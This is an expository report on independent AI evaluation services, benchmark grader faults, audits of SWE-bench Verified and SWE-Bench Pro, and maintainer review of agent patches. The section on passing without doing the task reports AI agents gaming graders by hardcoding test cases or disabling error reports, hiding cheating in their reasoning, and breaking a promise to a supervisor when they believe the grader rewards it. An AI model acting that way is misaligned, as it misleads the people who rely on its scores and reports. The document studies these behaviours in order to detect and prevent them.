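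In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, covers whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently did or are about to. During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question about simultaneous work was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, but no question on the checklist would have caught them. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

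AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, although there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls it. The gap in AEF-1 is more serious for a leaderboard than for an assessment of one company, because money from any entrant creates a conflict with all the others. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product join discussions but not vote on the recommendations affected. A service could similarly let experts with such ties advise on tasks but not do the grading.

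An independent operator also needs money every year. Hanbury and colleagues noted that research grants usually end while computing bills continue, and suggested public funding at first and a public-private partnership later. A service that rotates its tasks must also keep paying for new ones, and often for experts to grade the results.

Charities have paid for much independent testing so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. A pooled fund weakens the link between a company's payment and its score. But the companies could still share an interest in easy tests, or jointly threaten to stop paying. Multi-year commitments would help. So would two rules from *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, that no evaluator should depend on a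 single funder and that companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. Such an industry body could have ample money and good access to models, but outsiders' trust in it would depend on who governed it. Government testing is another option. The American standards agency NIST has long tested competing face recognition products on images it keeps secret, and Truong and colleagues rate trust in it as high.

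### Why builders also want private tests

The main argument for a shared service is that it allows comparison, though it also saves buyers from each paying for the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, considers outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading AI companies, says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

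Others argue that serious builders should mainly test their own work. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. TheSequence's *Every Company's Last eXam* (2026) predicts that every important task an agent does inside a company will need its own evaluation. Neither source is neutral, since Wang co-founded an AI company and the TheSequence essay comes from someone involved with LayerLens, an evaluation business. Their view still has a sound basis, because doing well on a benchmark shows only that a system did well on that benchmark, as IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky points out in McConnon's *AI's new benchmark rule*.

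The water-filter manufacturer, for instance, could collect old market reports and note which recommendations its managers found useful and which they rejected. A test built from these would reflect the company's budget and appetite for risk, which a general test can't account for. The manufacturer could run the test the same afternoon a supplier changed its agent, without showing confidential plans to an outside operator.

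But private tests become less reliable with repeated use, just as public ones do. A team that adjusts its agent every week against the same 200 cases gets far more feedback than most leaderboards would allow, and no outsider counts the attempts. The builder also has an interest in tests that its agent passes. Customers therefore have little reason to rely on the score, even if the builder is honest.

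*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models while keeping the tasks private. This would give outsiders some check on the results, though the company would still have chosen the tasks and could have tuned its own model to them. A builder can also use a shared service to check its private test. If its agent's score on that test rises for a year but stays flat on new sealed tasks of the same kind, the team has probably been tuning the agent to the private test's 200 cases.

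## Tasks a program can grade, and how the checks go wrong

A program can grade thousands of trials in the time a person takes to read one, and it applies the same standard to every agent. It can still pass bad work (a *false accept*) or fail good work (a *false reject*).

### What a pass establishes

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. A match doesn't show that the agent worked the answer out. Some graders accept any reply that contains the stored answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass a few tasks in TAU-bench, a simulated customer-service test, by printing the entire database, because the output would contain the right text. Graders can also reject correct answers, often because of formatting. The grader for MATH, a set of competition problems, looked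 for the answer after the word "Answer:", so it could fail a correct answer laid out differently.

Passing *unit tests*, like those for the leap-day bug in Task A, shows that the code works on the inputs the tests try. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, is to add a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the feature. Tests can also fail a correct fix. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests for a repair to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. An agent that fixed the bug without creating a function of that name would fail.

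A grader can also use randomly generated inputs (fuzz testing), but the variety of the inputs matters as well as their number. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

When a task changes something, such as a booking, the grader can inspect the final state. A pass shows that the records it inspects ended up as expected, but not how they got that way. Some TAU-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it would pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

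Inspection can reject good work, as it did in OSWorld, the desktop test. Some of its graders find information on live websites by its position in the page's code. Changes to those websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

A *simulation score* measures how well the agent's work performs in a model of the world. Suppose an agent writes a program to control an office's heating, and a simulator calculates the temperature and fuel use over a winter. A good score shows that the program works in the simulated office. If the simulator leaves out wear, a program that switches the boiler on and off every few seconds could pass, even though it would soon ruin a real boiler. A program that sensibly turns the heating down as the office fills up could fail if the simulator leaves out the heat from people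 and computers.

A *formal proof* is the strongest of these checks. The agent writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows logically, so a pass establishes that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. For software, the statement can cover every possible input, which no set of unit tests can do.

But the checker verifies only the proof, not whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For Task A, someone might write that the function accepts 29 February in leap years and rejects it in all others, and define a leap year as any year divisible by four. Most century years, including 2100, are divisible by four but aren't leap years. The checker would pass a function that accepts 29 February 2100. It would also reject every correct function, since nobody can prove that a correct function meets a wrong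 definition. Somebody who knows the calendar has to read the statement, although this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Unit tests are the usual graders for coding agents, and OpenAI has audited two widely used sets of tasks that rely on them. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, drew its tasks from bug reports in 12 Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks, with three experts for each. It kept 500 and released them with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

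Those 5,097 reviews didn't remove all the faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the bug report didn't mention, like the function name in pylint.
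- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task came from a change that fixed three separate problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The bug report described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the share of faulty tasks among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole test.

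Contamination made it unlikely that the faults lowered every model's score equally. One task required a setting called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, and used it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. A model that remembered the project could therefore pass a task that a better programmer who had never seen the project would fail.

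Tests that are too lenient can also change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect patches, and report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs 484 of its tasks.

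### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, examined 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, the project's original code had treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The programmers later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so a correct solution would fail.

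OpenAI later ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

In one review, OpenAI had AI agents investigate each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by looking at nearby code. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

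In the other, five experienced software engineers examined every flagged task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Both reviews found mainly four types of fault:

- *Overly strict tests* require a particular way of writing the code that the instructions don't mention.
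- *Underspecified instructions* leave out something that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading instructions* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false accepts, while the other faults mostly cause false rejects. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the types of fault that the agents had reported.

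OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because people reviewed only the flagged tasks and nobody reports checking a sample of the other 445. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks with lenient tests, which produce few failures. The true share could also be lower, because engineers who see only suspicious tasks may come to expect faults.

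The pass rate shows that models were passing broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 19.7%. If at least 27.4% of tasks were broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, even if every failure was on a broken task. The tests may have been lenient, or the model may have filled in missing details correctly or been exposed to the original solutions.

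OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It suggested that experienced programmers write new tasks specifically for testing models, because a test taken from a real project was written to check one change. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

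VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an even more critical audit, in which the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. But Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, and it used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, so OpenAI's audit is stronger evidence.

### Passing without doing the task

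The faults described so far can affect an agent that is trying to do the task, and an agent can also exploit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls it *grader gaming* when an agent scores well without solving the intended task.

This is possible because the check is only a stand-in for the task. In Task A, the operator wants a function that reads dates correctly, but the grader only checks whether certain tests pass. An agent could write code that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected results, or delete the part of the program that reports the error. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with patches of this general kind, which added only one percentage point to its score.

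Other flaws let an agent pass nearly every task using the same method. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for such flaws. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack produced a method that got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. It found 219 flaws in all. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, trusted results the agent could have altered, or left the answers where the agent could read them.

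BenchJack could study each benchmark's code in advance, so this result shows what is possible, not how often agents do it. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. HAL's logs also contained shortcuts, including invented numbers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently try more often, and AISI thinks the details of their training matter a lot. The tasks involved breaking into systems, so the rates may not apply to ordinary programming.

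Training could make the problem worse. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

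Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

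The copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two copies.

In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues measured how far behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. The o3 versions were not finished products, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Still, an operator should expect some agents to look for gaps between the task and the check, especially if their models were trained with graders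 that had similar gaps.

### Testing the grader before the agents

The easiest precaution is to submit the reference solution. If the grader fails it, something is wrong with the task. But this can't reveal an overly strict test, because the programmers wrote the test for that solution. The original repair to pylint passes because it contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the test requires. To find an overly strict test, the operator must either get another repair from a programmer who hasn't seen the original or look closely at why good agents fail.

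The operator should also submit work that ought to fail. An empty submission would have exposed the TAU-bench problem. Meta's ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, it requires every test to pass the original program and fail a dummy. A dummy reveals only the most lenient tests, however, so submissions that are nearly right are more informative. For example, the tests for registering without an email address had been changed to fit a new version of the code, so they would probably have failed an empty submission even though they did not check for that feature.

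Unusual results can also point to a faulty check. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for easy tasks that every agent fails, because those tasks may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, because those agents may have found a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, the researchers found a fault in the grader after noticing that agents kept passing one kind of task. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

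Several checks are better than one if they can fail independently, but two sets of tests by the same programmer may share a misunderstanding. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a good arrangement for agents that improve scientific software. The agent has no access to the final test data, a separate evaluation agent calculates the score with a standard program, and an auditing agent looks for cheating in every transcript. The researchers compared the auditor's verdicts with human judgment.

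The operator also has to decide how to combine the checks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and all others get a weighted score. A tidy patch that doesn't work therefore earns no marks, but a single faulty blocking criterion would give every good solution a zero. Datacurve's DeepSWE tries to avoid overly strict criteria by using hand-written graders, which, according to Epoch AI, check what the software does instead of how the agent wrote it.

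Reading transcripts can reveal how an agent passed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several language models flag suspicious trials for people to check. The reviewing models became more accurate when CAISI gave them the reference solution, examples of what to look for, and clearer rules for the task. CAISI once forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. A reviewer applying that rule could wrongly flag an agent for downloading the code.

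Transcripts also reveal problems other than cheating. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty tools. But transcripts don't fully record what a model knew or intended. AISI's work on cheating found that models often didn't mention it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and says only that no model has cheated undetected "to the best of our knowledge".

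For Task A, the precautions would work like this:

| Precaution | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the reference solution | A missing package, or a test with the wrong expected date | A test that requires a function name found only in that solution |
| Submit another correct repair | That unfair function name | A hidden requirement that both repairs happen to meet |
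| Submit the unrepaired code | Tests that never try 29 February | Tests that try it only in 2024 |
| Submit wrong repairs, such as one that works only in 2024 or one that accepts 29 February every year | Tests with too few dates | Mistakes nobody thought to try, such as accepting 29 February 2100 |
| Add hidden tests by another programmer | A patch written to fit the visible tests | A mistake about the calendar that both programmers make |
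| Read the transcript | A repair copied from the project's history, or an attempt to interfere with the tests | A repair the model remembers from training, or an honest mistake that the reader also overlooks |

Operators can use BenchJack to repair tests as well as attack them. Wang and colleagues alternately found and fixed flaws in four benchmarks that had no fundamental design problems. The share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero within three rounds. Another tool or a stronger model might still find flaws.

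Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks if there is one. If a service keeps its tasks secret, publishing hidden requirements could give away part of the answer. Such a service could publish only the number and types of faults until it retires the tasks.

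## Valuable work that has no reliable check

Better tests can fix most of these faults, but only if somebody can say what a correct result would be. Software testers had already run into this limit by 1982, when the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", including those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". People who use such programs have no known answer to compare the output with.

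*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) covers 694 publications on test oracles, the means by which testers tell right behaviour from wrong. In 317 of them, the oracle comes from a formal description of what the program should do. In 245, testers derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on obvious signs of trouble, such as a crash. Only the remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, when a person has to judge, and much of that research tries to save the person's time.

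Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle produces false accepts, and an incomplete one produces false rejects. Measuring either error requires a ground truth that always gives the right answer, and nobody has one outside trivial cases. In practice, operators can only compare a grader with one they trust more.

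### Four reasons an oracle may be missing

Some tasks have many acceptable results. Two good programmers may organise the same feature differently, and two good reports on the Polish market may recommend different shops. An operator can still write a check if it can find something all good results have in common, such as how the finished program behaves.

In other cases there is a standard, but nobody has written it down. *AlphaEval* surveyed 27 companies with AI products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating them, and about 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. The remedy is to interview the people who judge the work and turn their answers into criteria. *AlphaEval* did this with seven companies, then revised the tasks with them. But experts forget to mention what seems obvious to them, and their standards change.

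Sometimes the quality of the work shows only later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function but printed the remaining lines directly. All the lines currently appear on the screen either way, so no test of the program's output could detect the difference. If a maintainer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen.

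Snorkel AI argues for testing this by making the agent work with the results of its earlier choices through several rounds of changes. That works for code because the operator can invent the next request, but the operator can't invent the next five years of the Polish market. The operator could set a task in the past, where the outcome is known, but the agent may know it too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, a set of office tasks, assume a date that has passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which an agent with web access can look up.

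Finally, experts may disagree. If one consultant values fast growth and another values safety, hiring a third won't reveal which of them is right. An operator can publish how the experts split, or ask the client whether it cares more about growth or safety.

Task B has all four problems. The manufacturer could reduce one of them by writing down its budget and the risks it won't take, but it would still have to wait years to see how the advice turned out. Task A avoids most of these problems if the service checks only whether the patch works, but not if it also checks whether the library's maintainers would want the patch in their code.

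### Checks that can catch some bad work

Even when nobody knows the right answer, it is often possible to show that an answer is wrong. *Metamorphic testing*, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, does this by comparing two outputs of the same program. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. In symbols, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related by Rᵢ, then the outputs must be related by Rₒ:

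Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, apart from rounding. If they multiply to 1.2, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing either correct value. But a program that returned 1 for every input would also pass. A relation that every correct program must satisfy causes no false rejects, but it can cause many false accepts.

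The relation doesn't have to be numerical. For example, a search for pages that mention either of two words shouldn't return fewer pages than a search for just one of them.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried metamorphic testing on three language models. They found 191 relations in earlier research, programmed 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests. One relation is that rewording a text without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. When they asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, it answered "neutral" for one wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase. On average, the models broke the relations in 18% of tests.

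Many of those violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 937 by hand, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) puts the share of real faults at about 62%. In the rest, the paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or the two answers might both have been acceptable despite differing. The models are old, so the 18% is a poor guide to current ones. False alarms will probably persist, because they come mainly from the ambiguity of language, and earlier language software had a similar rate.

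For Task B, an operator could give an agent the same saved web pages several times with small changes:

- Change the manufacturer's name. The recommendation should stay the same.
- Double the import costs. Entering the market shouldn't look more attractive.
- Halve the amount the manufacturer can afford to lose. The plan shouldn't become riskier.
- Add a law that bans the product. The recommendation must change.

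An agent that always recommended entering the market with the same plan would pass the first three relations, so the set needs at least one that requires a different answer. An agent's recommendations vary between trials, so the operator would have to run each version several times and compare how often each recommendation appears. With five trials per version, testing one relation takes ten trials, and each may involve hours of research. Terragni lists relations for agents among the open problems.

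Testers can also compare the outputs of two programs that different teams wrote independently. If two agents use the same definition but estimate that 2 million and 9 million Polish households buy water filters, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both agents may have used the same unreliable web page.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

METR (2026) measured how much results change when patches are judged by whether maintainers would want them instead of whether they pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by AI agents for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest.

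The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and decided whether to accept it or ask for changes. METR didn't tell them who had written it. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. That made the review more lenient than usual.

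Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

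METR gives the 24.2-point gap a standard error of 2.7 points, but that understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Redoing the adjustment with those two values gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, both of which are large.

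It also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so the variation may reflect differences between reviewers as much as differences in the code.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- *Code quality*: the patch was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- *Breaking other code*: the patch fixed the bug but damaged something else.
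- *Core functionality*: the patch didn't fix the bug properly.

The last two are ordinary false accepts, which better tests might have caught. Code quality is different, because the tests were never meant to measure it. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

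METR also converted the results into a "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fairly similar in length.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The agents' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers graded the work than when the tests did. But when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

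METR draws cautious conclusions from the study. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, so the comparison isn't on equal terms. Better prompts might fix many of the quality problems, so the results don't establish a limit on what the models can do. The study covered part of one benchmark with one scaffold, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. All five models are more than a year old, and the gap may be different for current ones.

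The 68% may be the most useful number for an evaluation service. Current maintainers turned down about a third of those human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. The artificial setting or changed standards may explain some of the rejections, but a single maintainer's decision clearly isn't ground truth.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode tries to turn maintainers' judgment into criteria that can be applied to any agent's patch. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. The original set had 150 tasks, so it took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. As well as deciding which criteria are blocking, the maintainers can choose from several kinds of check. For the leap-day bug in Task A, they might look like this:

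| What the grader checks | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The repair works | It runs hidden tests | The function reads 29 February 2024 correctly |
| A repair with an unexpected design works | A language model adapts the tests to the agent's code, then the tests run | The agent gave a new function a different name |
| The rest of the project still works and meets its formatting rules | It runs the project's own commands | The library still builds without warnings |
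| The agent's own tests are useful | It runs them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail | A test that never tries 29 February would pass there, so it doesn't count |
| The patch does only what it should | It limits which files and how many lines can change | The patch leaves the time-zone code alone |
| The code is well written | A language model reads the patch and scores it on a written criterion | The patch uses the library's existing calendar function |

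The score has to rank good solutions as well as reject bad ones, so each task's author also writes four solutions of different quality and checks that their scores spread out between 0% and 100%.

Cognition made version 2.0 stricter, with 43% more blocking criteria, and emphasized what it calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent fixes both. In Task A, for example, a second function, which reads dates together with times, might also crash on 29 February.

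This brings FrontierCode close to a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, where tests required things that the instructions didn't mention. Unlike those, FrontierCode's requirements are supposed to be ones a competent programmer could work out from the code. Whether a programmer could do so is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro didn't fully agree on which tasks were broken.

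Cognition doesn't treat a project's merged code as the standard either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged code, up from 60% in the first version. Checking often turned up unusual cases that the merged code got wrong, and during one automated audit, an agent found a security flaw in a project's merged code.

When version 2.0 launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on it with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had opened with the model's score on version 1.1.

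SWE-2's score probably fell because the new tasks are harder for models of its kind, rather than because Cognition had tuned it to the old version. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, whose score fell by almost the same amount (26.5 points, against 26.1 for SWE-2). Cognition also published the unflattering result itself. It still has a conflict of interest, because it sells coding agents and owns the test that ranks them, and the tasks are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page isn't an independent check, since it takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

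Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though they define errors as false accepts in one place and as all wrong verdicts in another. A more convincing test would show patches that passed to other maintainers of the same projects, without telling them the score. If those maintainers accepted the patches about as often as they accepted good human ones, the criteria would reflect more than one person's taste.

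### Do scores overstate how useful agents are?

METR's study is often relevant to a broader argument about evaluation platforms, which runs as follows:

1. Platforms mostly score work that is cheap to check.
2. Much valuable work is not cheap to check.
3. Developers and buyers pay attention to scores.
4. Therefore, scores make agents look more useful than they are.

The conclusion follows only if agents do worse on the work nobody scores, or on the unscored aspects of scored work. If they did equally well there, the scores would give the right impression by luck.

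There is decent evidence that platforms favour work that is easy to check. *AlphaEval* cites an analysis of 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, which found that they concentrate on programming and poorly match the occupations where most labour and economic value lie. Ease of checking is probably not the only reason, since the people who build benchmarks are often programmers and can take ready-made tasks from public code.

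Some newer benchmarks pay for expert judgment. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where experts compare an agent's work with a professional's, and APEX-Agents, where a language model checks work in banking, consulting and law against a rubric. But the tasks in all three are self-contained. The agent gets one fixed request and submits one set of results. It can't ask questions and has no wider company strategy to consider. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files that the agent has to sort through, but its instructions are still self-contained.

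The need to grade the work may therefore shape the tasks even when people do the grading. A one-shot version of Task B would have to state how much the manufacturer can afford to lose, whereas a good consultant would have to find that out, perhaps from owners who disagree. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on these benchmarks. But they think high scores would mean that people spend more of their time delegating and checking work, as programmers already do, not that agents could take over whole jobs.

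Task B and the companies in *AlphaEval*'s survey make it hard to dispute that much valuable work takes a lot of effort to check. But this doesn't mean that work that is easy to check is worth less. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem from 1611 about the densest way to pack equal balls. Hales and a team then rewrote the proof in formal language, which took until 2014, and a computer checked it. Finding the proof was extremely hard, but checking it was routine once it was in formal language.

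*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that removes the main contribution from the code of published computer science papers and asks agents to write something better than the researchers' own version. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers, with five hours for each and no internet access.

The value of a piece of work is separate from how easily someone can check it. An operator should choose tasks for their value, then look for a way to grade them, and publish a list of the valuable kinds of work it had to leave out. The difficulty of checking can also change. FrontierCode made part of code quality checkable, though this took 40 hours per task.

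The claim about attention has the least support here. Developers care about scores. Cognition used one to introduce SWE-2, and Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena before a release. These examples show what developers think will impress buyers, but not what buyers rely on. Many of the companies in *AlphaEval*'s survey doubted that model updates improved their products, so at least some buyers don't assume that a higher score means a better product.

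As for whether agents do worse on what nobody scores, METR's study is good evidence for one kind of work. A newer comparison points the same way. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench publishes one solve rate that ignores design preferences and the score of a "taste judge", and a "tasteful" solve rate that includes them. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both for four models:

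| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
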